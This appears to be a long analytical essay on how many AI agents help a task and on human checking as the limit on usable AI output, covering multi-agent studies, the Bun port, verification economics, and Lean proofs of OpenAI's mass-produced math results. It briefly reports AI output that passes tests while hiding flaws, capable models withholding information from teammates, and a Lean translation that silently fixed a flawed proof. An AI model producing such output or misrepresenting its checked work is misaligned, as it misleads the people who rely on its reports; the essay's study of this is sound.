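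The amount of reading rises roughly with the square of the team's size. Over three rounds, two agents write six messages and read earlier messages 15 times in total. Four agents read earlier messages 66 times, and eight agents 276 times.

Models can perform worse on long texts, which might explain the decline without any failure of coordination. Li and colleagues tested this by padding every conversation to the same length with filler, and accuracy still peaked and then fell as they added agents. In abstract algebra, the large Qwen model scored 61 per cent with two agents, 73 per cent with four and 65 per cent with eight. But they asked only 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the difference between four agents and eight is four answers out of 51.

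The same pattern appeared in several subjects and in a second system, AutoGen, where agents debate more freely. AutoGen's score in abstract algebra dropped from 75 per cent with five agents to 50 per cent with six. Unhelpful messages may be one cause. In the transcript of a discussion of Aristotle by four or five agents, Li and colleagues found apologies, redundant praise and a misreading of the question that distracted from the correct reading.

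Teams can grow much larger with a different layout, in which agents pass information only to their neighbours in a network. Li and colleagues describe work by Chen Qian and others in which results followed an S-shaped curve as such teams grew to hundreds or thousands of agents. Performance eventually levelled off but didn't collapse at six or eight agents.

### Teams that build software

Wu and colleagues tested Brooks's rule about late software projects on AI agents. They had teams of one to 32 agents build eight small web applications, including a library system and a birthday reminder. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, but tokens per agent fell until teams had about eight members and then rose.

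Wu and colleagues treat eight agents as the most efficient team size, but they don't report how well the applications worked at each size. An agent may use few tokens because it has little left to do or because its team is well organised. If the applications were equally good at every size, a single agent would have been the most efficient, because it used the fewest tokens in total.

They then compared their surgical team of agents with two existing systems on five applications. The team completed 84 per cent of the required functions, while MetaGPT, which gives agents the roles of a software company, completed 51 per cent. The team used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT, so its organisation may account for only part of the gain. It also scored 86 per cent against 82 per cent for Claude Code, the single-agent comparison. The two used about the same number of tokens, but the team took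 a third longer. The four-point lead means little, because the team's own score for an equipment-lending application was 78 per cent in the comparison with MetaGPT and 100 per cent in the one with Claude Code.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two agents writing code together can also do worse than one.

### Many attempts and a reliable test

Extra agents are far more useful when someone can test each answer cheaply. If one attempt at a programming problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k separate attempts succeeds is

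1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 500 give 99 per cent. The agents don't need to communicate, so there is almost no coordination overhead. Without a test, however, nobody could tell which of the 100 programs was correct.

The test has to be very accurate. If it also passes 1 per cent of the wrong programs, 100 attempts will produce on average one correct and one wrong program that pass. The firm would then have to check both in some other way.

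The formula also assumes that every problem has the same chance of success. If a model solves each problem in one half of a set on 2 per cent of attempts and never solves any in the other half, more attempts will eventually solve only the first half. Bertalanič and Fortuna cite *Large language monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and others, as establishing that accuracy rises at a measurable rate with the number of samples.

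Their own data also contradict their claim that separate samples are uncorrelated by construction. On one of the multiple-choice tests, Qwen2.5-7B's first-round answers had a ceiling of 1.1 before any agent had seen another's work. This correlation does less harm when a reliable test can identify correct answers, because one correct answer is then enough.

### The port of Bun

Programmers at Anthropic have used far more agents at once than most of the experiments did. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript software. In 2026 its co-founder Jarred Sumner, who now works at Anthropic, used Claude agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust.

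The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes the developer's account of how he organised the agents. He split the work into four parts, each with its own working copy of the code, and ran 16 agents on each part. He told all 64 agents not to run slow commands, including Rust's standard build tool. The agents translated 535,496 lines in about two days, or roughly 4,200 lines per agent per day. Each change went through two adversarial reviews before an agent saved it. The result didn't compile at first, and the agents needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 errors.

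The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces other parts of Sumner's account on his blog. Sumner began the port as an experiment with a new model and didn't expect it to work. He spent most of the project's 11 days reading the agents' output and having Claude change the process when he found problems. He was confident in the result partly because he had a test suite with a million checks that works whichever language Bun is written in. Willison later found the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude program on his computer and concluded that the new version was in use on millions of devices.

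Anthropic says in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that its developers moved ten code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, to new languages within a month. Anthropic sells the models involved and chose which projects to describe. These accounts also have no control group. Nobody ran the Bun port with one agent or with 16, so the accounts can't show how much faster 64 agents were.

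Sumner's timetable limits what extra agents could have added. The translation took only about two of the 11 days, so even if twice as many agents had finished it in one, the whole project would have been 9 per cent shorter.

### Which tasks suit a team

The Bun port had two advantages that the Minecraft tasks lacked. Agents could translate many files at the same time. The old program also defined most of what the new one should do, so the agents had far less to agree on than a team designing a program from scratch.

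Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that whether a task can be divided matters more than how difficult it is. Financial analysis and Minecraft scored about the same on the study's 0-to-1 complexity scale (0.407 and 0.419), but teams did much better than single agents on financial analysis and much worse on Minecraft. The main difference was that agents could research parts of the financial questions separately, while each step in Minecraft depended on the one before.

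A reliable test can make up for agents' tendency to repeat each other's mistakes, as it does with repeated attempts at a programming problem. The debating agents had no such test and could only compare opinions. Sumner's agents could use compiler errors and a million assertions to find and correct mistakes, even ones they had all made.

The evidence on tools is less clear. Kim and colleagues argue that teams are poorly suited to tasks with many tools, because each agent's share of the budget is too small to use the tools well. But the set of office tasks involved 16 tools, more than any other set, and was one of only three in which at least one kind of team gained 5 per cent or more.

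### Whether stronger models change the results

Stronger models usually gain less from working in teams. In financial analysis, Google's models completed 28 per cent of the tasks alone and 74 per cent in centralised teams, a gain of 46 percentage points. OpenAI's models went from 47 per cent to 79 per cent, a gain of 33 points. Kim and colleagues used this conclusion as the title of the journal version of their paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

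Very weak models do not benefit from working in a team. In Li and colleagues' experiments, only the larger models gained from discussion. Teams therefore seem most useful when a model can do the parts of a task but often fails at the whole task.

Larger models also agree with each other more. When Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 32-billion-parameter one, the ceiling for debating teams fell on all three tests, to 1.3 on GSM-Hard and almost exactly 1 on the other two. The larger models agreed more partly because more of their answers were correct.

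More capable models don't always cooperate better either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in groups whose members were told to maximise the group's revenue and could share information at no cost. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Explicit rules for communication roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the skill to cooperate, and small rewards for sharing helped those that had withheld information.

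All of these comparisons keep the task the same while the model improves. In practice, people give better models bigger jobs, much as Gustafson's colleagues used a faster computer to run larger simulations. Sumner tried the Bun port because he had access to a new model, and he divided it among 64 agents because fewer would have taken longer. The newest models in the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were from 2025. They checked their predictions on newer models only for web research, where teams had never gained more than 9 per cent. It is therefore unclear how much a team of the latest models would add on work that divides as easily as the Bun port.

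## Checking by people as a limit on usable output

Sumner's agents had a test suite with a million checks, but most work has nothing like it. No program can tell an investment firm whether a report has judged a company correctly, so somebody has to read the report and decide. The simplest model of that situation trusts only what a person has checked:

trusted output = the smaller of P and V

P is the number of items produced. V is verification capacity, the number of items that people can check to a stated standard in the same time. The analyst's agents produce 400 reports a day and she can check 20, so extra agents would help only if P fell below 20.

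### When unchecked work still pays

That model is too strict, because people use unchecked work all the time. Suppose a correct report is worth $100 to the analyst's firm, a wrong one costs L dollars if the firm relies on it, and a share e of the reports are wrong. If she catches every error in the reports she reads and the firm uses all the others unread, then

daily value = P × (1 − e) × $100 − (P − V) × e × L

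A quarter of her reports are wrong. If the firm used only the reports she had checked and passed, it would gain $1,500 a day. If it used all of them, the result would vary widely with the cost of an error.

| Cost of a wrong report | Checked reports only | All 400 reports | All 800 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,500 | $20,500 | $40,500 |
| $300 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 | $1,500 | −$65,000 | −$135,000 |

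Using unchecked reports is profitable when the error rate is below 100 / (100 + L), where L is the loss in dollars from each error. If each error loses $1,000, the threshold is about 9 per cent. The firm's error rate is above that, so it should discard its 380 unread reports. If a better model cut the error rate to 5 per cent, each unread report would be worth $45 on average, and the firm should use them all. Greater accuracy can therefore raise usable output even when adding agents can't.

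Real checkers also miss errors. The analyst spends 24 minutes on each report. Suppose she catches 90 per cent of errors at that pace, but only 60 per cent if she rushes through 40 reports at 12 minutes each. If each missed error costs $1,000, her 20 careful checks yield 15 good reports and let through half an error on average, for a net gain of $1,000. The 40 rushed checks yield 30 good reports and let through four errors, for a net loss of $1,000. Her firm could say it had doubled its verification capacity only if it accepted a lower standard of checking.

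### Why checking doesn't get cheaper along with writing

A person would need five hours to write one of these reports and 24 minutes to check it. If an agent writes it instantly, the whole job takes 24 minutes instead of 5.4 hours, which is 13.5 times faster. Checking is then the sequential step in Amdahl's law, so only faster checking could speed up the job further.

Checking a machine's answer takes at least as long as reading it, and usually longer. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that a researcher may have to go back to the original sources, reproduce a result, ask another expert or run an experiment, even when the answer turns out to be right. A long summary of familiar material may be easier to assess than a short answer containing an assumption that takes days to investigate. Celik and Al-Hashimi also note that people use AI to work in fields they know less well, where a novice can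 take days to judge a claim that a specialist could judge in minutes.

### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

The most ambitious theory of this problem comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They line up every task in an economy and give each one two costs. In simplified form, these are

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show ÷ expert's experience

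Checking a result can take milliseconds, as when a compiler rejects faulty code, or years, as when a venture capitalist waits to learn whether an investment was sound. Experts may need less time because they can often foresee a bad outcome. A firm automates a task if a machine does it for less than a person's wage, and it can afford to check the result if verification fits its budget. These two conditions divide tasks into four groups.

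| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Cheaper for a person | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply and people can afford to check. Suppose machines can cheaply do 60 per cent of tasks, people can afford to check 50 per cent, and the verifiable share is 35 per cent. The gap is ten percentage points, but it understates the danger, because machines can cheaply do 25 per cent of tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the larger figure drives the risk.

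If computing power then rises by half, machines can do 90 per cent of tasks. People can still check only 50 per cent, and the verifiable share might reach 45. The risky group grows from 25 to 45 per cent of tasks. The authors expect firms to automate those tasks anyway and produce what they call "counterfeit utility", such as software that passes every test but contains a hidden security hole. In their equations, this work uses up resources without adding to real output.

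### Where future checkers come from

Experts acquire much of their judgement by doing routine work when they are young, and that is the work machines take over first. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop and describe it with a short equation:

yearly change in experience = routine work + deliberate practice − d × experience

Suppose d, the share of experience that fades each year, is 0.1, and people spend half their time on routine work and a tenth on practice. Experience settles at (0.5 + 0.1) / 0.1 = 6 units. If automation cuts routine work to a tenth of their time and nothing replaces it, experience falls to 2 units and the cost of every check triples. A budget that used to cover work whose errors show up within six months then covers only work whose errors show up within two months.

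With these numbers, half of the fall takes about seven years, so a firm that stops hiring juniors could save money for a long time before noticing a shortage of people to check its work. Firms could make up the loss with simulated practice, and Catalini and colleagues think AI could make such training much better. They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts' corrections become training data for the systems that replace them.

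### The private incentive to skip a check

A firm may skip checks that would be worth making for society as a whole. Suppose a check costs $50 and prevents an expected $200 of harm, but the firm would bear only 20 per cent of that harm. The check would save the firm only $40, so the firm skips it. It would start checking if a court or an insurer made it bear more than a quarter of the harm. Catalini and colleagues derive the general result and add that each firm's checks also create tools and precedents that help others, for which the firm gets no reward. They recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance.

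### What the model derives and what it assumes

Some conclusions follow from the equations. If more computing power lowers only the cost to automate, machines eventually do every task cheaply, but the share of tasks that can be verified is limited to what people can afford to check. If people do less routine work and don't practice more, their experience declines too. Firms check too little when they bear only part of the harm they cause.

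The claim that the gap is bound to widen rests on the theory's main assumption, that computing power affects the cost to automate but not the cost to verify, which depends only on people. The paper offers no measurements to support this assumption. It also reclassifies a check as execution once the check becomes measurable and a machine can do it, as with a software test, so checking stays human partly by definition.

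The paper does consider using machines to check other machines. The cost to verify then falls as computing power grows, which would close the gap. But the paper also multiplies the rate at which AI drifts from what people want by a penalty "much greater than 1", because the two machines may share blind spots. The debating agents showed that shared errors are a real problem, but the paper doesn't derive the size of the penalty or estimate it from data.

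The paper also treats experience inconsistently. In the missing junior loop, losing experience makes checks more expensive. Elsewhere, experts' wages rise faster than their experience, so a more experienced checker costs more per check, and losing experience would make checks cheaper. Separating one expert's experience from the total supply could reconcile the two, but the paper uses the same symbol for both.

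The formula also counts waiting as work, although an investor who waits eight years for a result can do other things in the meantime. The paper justifies this by saying that she is responsible for the outcome throughout, which is fair for an insurer but exaggerates the burden on someone who can back out early.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main version. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

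The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of that came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's pull requests after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that adopting AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46. Two other methods gave smaller effects that could be due to chance, so it is more certain that AI increased pull requests than by how much.

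The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The amount of human checking rose even though these shares fell. If the shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same baseline, then for every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end. People reviewed 89 of the 100 and about 211 of the 310. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

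The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it would probably have risen if unreviewed changes had been much worse. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, but it fell from 91 to 85 per cent, so the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent.

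The study supports the view that human checking limits output, but suggests that the limit can be loosened. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Yet output doubled, because the company let machines review most changes and stopped requiring people to look at all of them. Many of the old reviews may have been unnecessary, or the company may be building up problems that will appear later. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

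### More code and few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, because so many developers now use AI privately that current non-users make a poor comparison. The effects of adopting a tool shrank at each step from writing code to publishing software.

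| Stage | Output with all AI tools, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, while releases rose by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, mostly human. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace the other. Plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of the other only when the elasticity is above 1. They estimate it at 0.25, which means the scarce input limits output.

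If human effort stays fixed and the previous stage produces A times as much as before, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ (theta) is the percentage rise in output from 1 per cent more input from the previous stage, and the exponents follow from the 0.25. With θ at 0.5, twice as much code raises output at the next stage by 21 per cent, ten times as much by 26 per cent, and an unlimited amount by no more than 26 per cent. Weitzman's researchers, with more ideas than they could process, were in much the same position.

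The evidence for a human bottleneck is fairly good, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck is checking. Demirer and colleagues didn't measure the time spent on reviews. The steepest fall, from lines to files, may mean only that AI writes long-winded code. Counts of projects and releases also miss some kinds of progress. A developer who adds three times as many features to one program and publishes it on the usual date has the same number of projects and releases as before.

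Their model also assumes part of the result, because it treats unreviewed AI output as contributing nothing unless a stage is fully automatic. But the company that He and colleagues studied merged thousands of unreviewed changes, and its software kept working well enough that developers rarely reverted them.

App store data are a closer test of usable output. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four stores that Demirer and colleagues examined. They suggest that the extra apps may be poor or that users may need time to find them, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

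### Open-source maintainers and academic referees

A company can tell its staff to review more code, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who can stop. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author had reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI, a share that stayed steady from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That difference disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

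The rate was much lower for contributors the study calls fleet operators, a label that suggests people who run many agents. It fell below 30 per cent overall, and to about 40 per cent among projects active throughout. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines.

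Other evidence on the effort of checking each item is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, although requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. Agents may get narrower tasks, which would explain the speed. The study by He and colleagues, which controlled for size and author, found the opposite. It also cites a 2025 paper by Xu and others, which found that AI-assisted code leaves maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

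Academic review is similarly limited by reviewers' time, because the people who write papers also referee them. Suppose every paper gets three reviews of six hours each and each researcher submits one paper a year, so each must spend 18 hours a year reviewing. If AI helps them write three papers each, that rises to 54 hours, and journals that can't get that much reviewing must reject more papers without review or accept shallower reviews.

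Mathematicians already have a backlog of this sort. According to Celik and Al-Hashimi, mathematicians were still working through OpenAI's long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, when the company released more than 700 others a month later. These were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some. At two weeks each, one specialist would need about 30 years to check them all. Formal proof can shorten the checking for some results, but people still have to work out what the results mean and which ones matter.

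### Verification debt

Not all of those manuscripts need attention now. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term verification debt for checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a claim, and they say that delay alone doesn't create it. A researcher can leave a speculative idea unchecked for years without incurring this debt, until she designs an experiment around the idea or uses it to support another claim.

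The risk of error grows with each further step in an argument. If a conclusion depends on ten claims, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 per cent. A mistake in the first claim needs only one correction if it is found before anyone builds on that claim, but finding it at the end may mean redoing the other nine.

Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that research teams keep a map of their claims, showing what each one depends on and who has checked it. Before an important decision, a named person would have to make sure the team had checked the claims behind it, or openly accept the risk. They admit that checking everything would bring science to a halt. Their proposal is a commentary and includes no trial of whether teams would keep such a map up to date.

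The company with nine times as many unreviewed changes may have almost nothing to fix or a great deal, and it would have to check some of the changes to find out. Calling these changes a "debt" wrongly suggests that the amount is known, as a loan balance is.

### Checking a sample

The best reply to the claim that human checking caps usable output is that checking a sample may be enough. People have never inspected every bolt or audited every receipt. If an analyst checks n reports at random and finds no errors, she can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. So if she finds no errors in 300 reports, the rate is probably below 1 per cent, whether there are ten thousand reports in total or ten million.

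Catalini and colleagues say that sampling is inevitable, but the cost to verify in their model has no term for volume. This is a serious problem for the model, because 300 checks spread over ten million reports cost almost nothing per report.

How much sampling helps depends on how much an error costs. The table assumes that a correct report is still worth $100 and that she finds no errors.

| Cost of a wrong report | Error rate below which unchecked use pays | Clean checks needed | Working days at 20 a day |
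|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9.1% | 33 | 2 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 150 |
| $1 million | 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,500 |

The last row represents six years of work. Her firm would probably replace the model several times before she finished, and each new model would make the old checks less relevant. Sampling therefore works well for minor errors, but badly for rare disasters and for errors that occur together. If a data source is right for years and then fails, every report that uses it will be wrong in the same week, and checking last year's sample won't reveal the problem. A checker also can't count errors that she can't yet recognise.

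### Reputation and use

Reputation lets people rely on past checking instead of repeating it. A client who has found an accountant reliable for ten years doesn't go through this year's figures line by line. The accountant also has a reason to stay careful, because she could lose the client over one bad mistake. Neither reason for trust applies well to someone who can create a new online identity for free, or to a familiar contributor who has started submitting a machine's work. Polished writing is also no longer a sign of effort.

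Open-source projects don't seem to rely on reputation as one would expect when they review AI-assisted work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most pull requests that people wrote with AI without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. When they worked without AI, they waited longer than core members. Their AI-assisted changes may have been small and safe, but a project that trusted people according to their record would normally look harder at strangers.

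The remaining substitute is to release a product and see what happens. Users find faults that no reviewer would think of, and a developer can withdraw a bad update within hours. But an app that nobody uses gets no such test, and sorting good products from bad takes users' time. Demirer and colleagues cite a finding by Reimers and Waldfogel that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. A bad book does its reader little harm, but testing a product through use is dangerous when harm takes longer to appear. Catalini and colleagues give the example of thalidomide, which doctors prescribed to pregnant women for several years before anyone connected it with birth defects.

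## Whether machines can do the checking

The analyst can check only 20 reports a day because she reads each one herself. If software could check them as reliably as she does, checking capacity would grow with the number of chips, and human reading time would no longer limit usable output. Software such as a compiler already does this kind of checking for some work. For other work, the only machine checker available is a second language model, whose output is only an opinion.

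### Finding a solution and checking one

Suppose a host is choosing guests from a list of people. She has several conditions, each with three parts, and a choice of guests satisfies a condition if at least one of the parts is true.

1. Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays away.
2. Ann stays away, or Carl comes, or Dee comes.
3. Bob stays away, or Carl stays away, or Dee stays away.

A friend suggests inviting only Ann and Carl. Inviting Ann satisfies the first condition, inviting Carl satisfies the second, and leaving out Bob satisfies the third, so the list works. With four people there are only 16 possible guest lists, and the host could easily have found this one herself. With 100 people and 430 conditions, checking a suggested list takes at most 1,290 look-ups. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that tried a billion a second could need 40 trillion years.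 Good software skips nearly all of them and often succeeds with 100 people, but the search can still become very slow as the number of people grows.

Computer scientists call this puzzle 3-SAT. It belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve that quickly. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but most computer scientists think they do. If they are right, some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but can't always find quickly.

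In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially in the worst case. Even if the proof is right, it leaves open whether P equals NP, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, and the improved time may still be enormous. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps for n people would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 people. Two of the researchers who proposed the conjecture are examining the proof with a third expert, and they have stressed that their involvement doesn't certify it. A faster search would not make solutions harder to check, so the case for machine checking doesn't depend on whether the proof is right.

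How easily a claim can be checked depends on the claim. If someone says that a guest list can satisfy all 430 conditions, one such list proves it. If they say that no list can, nobody knows of a short proof that would work in every such case. A planner who claims to have found the cheapest route for a railway has the same difficulty, because she has to show that no other route is cheaper.

### How Lean checks a proof

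A proof can rule out infinitely many cases in a few lines, and a computer can check it if the author writes out every step. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing and checking such proofs. On paper, the proof that the square of every even number is even takes one line: if n = 2k, then n² = 4k² = 2(2k²).

In Lean, the author writes the statement using a definition of "even" such as "equal to twice some whole number". The proof must then supply that whole number, 2k², and justify each rearrangement with a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Authors can mark a gap in an unfinished proof with the word "sorry", but a finished proof must contain no "sorry" and no extra axioms. A fault in the kernel could let a bad proof through, so programmers keep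 it small and compare it with independently written versions.

Lean checks a student's proof and a machine's in the same way, regardless of anyone's reputation. The slow part used to be translating proofs into Lean by hand, but AI models can now do much of this work. OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours finding its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and 17 hours formalising and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof.

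### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, was far larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. These were chosen from the model's attempts at about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. They report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

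About 42 per cent of OpenAI's main results came with a complete Lean proof. If that share applies to the 372 families, about 156 had such a proof and 216 did not. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

Within a day of releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Leech and his co-authors consider repairs like these normal in advanced mathematics. OpenAI says an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos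 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

Within a day or so, people had found problems in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 per cent. The real error rate is unknown because nobody has checked them all. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

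Poor writing makes these proofs harder to check by hand. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who could not make sense of the paper presenting the model's claimed solution to one of his favourite problems.

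### What a formal proof leaves to people

A Lean proof establishes that a formal statement is true, but somebody still has to check that it is the intended statement. Small conventions can change its meaning. Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so it treats 3 − 5 as 0, and subtracting 5 from 3 and then adding it back gives 5 instead of 3. Someone who forgets this when translating a statement into Lean may prove something about the wrong quantity. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof, since there are no such primes.

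Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Machines can help with this too. The Tau Ceti Project, which works in Lean, uses AI reviewers to look for mistranslated and empty statements. These reviewers rely on judgment, so their verdicts are less certain than those of Lean's kernel.

A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for the same argument in Lean, and ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that the Lean version had passed might have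 concluded that the original proof was sound.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. For one estimate, the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the two reach different bounds by different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs. These differences matter most to mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the paper, because Lean may never have checked that step.

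Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result covers all possible texts, including contrived ones, so it is little help in estimating how often ordinary papers are mistranslated.

People also have to decide whether a true statement is new and whether it matters, because a kernel would accept a correct proof of a known result too. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in the August release used existing ideas without proper citation. A year earlier, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found solutions already in the literature.

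The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many things with them, some practical. He adds that people might also let AI understand and apply the ideas for them.

Formalisation still saves experts a great deal of time. Suppose an expert needs two 40-hour weeks to check a full proof, but only four hours to read a formal statement and its definitions and compare them with the original problem. One expert could check the 156 formalised results in about 16 weeks, but would need more than eight years for the other 216. Under these assumptions, Lean lets an expert check 20 times as many results in the same time. The expert's work still grows with the number of results, unless checking a sample of the statements is enough.

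### Tests that cover part of the job

Most software has tests instead of a proof, and tests cover only some of the possible cases. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers can receive 2⁶⁴ different pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 585,000 years. The million checks in Bun's test suite cover only a small part of what Bun might have to handle. They are useful because programmers chose them to cover the behaviour that users rely on.

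Tests can also be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, one of the sets of software repairs on which Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, or 27.6 per cent of the set. At least 59.4 per cent of these, about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, which amounts to at least 16 per cent of the whole set. The share is probably lower among the remaining problems, because faulty tests are one reason models often fail. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

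Faulty tests make models look worse than they are, and remembered answers make them look better. A developer can tolerate a test that occasionally rejects a correct program, because an agent can try again. But if the test rejects every reasonable solution, more attempts waste computation until somebody inspects the test.

Simulations have a similar weakness. An engineer can test a million bridge designs in simulated wind, but she learns only how they behave in the winds included. If the simulation overstates the strength of the steel, every design that relies on that strength will pass. Measurements on real bridges can reveal the mistake, so the simulation's reliability is limited by its last comparison with such measurements.

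### A weaker checker and a stronger model

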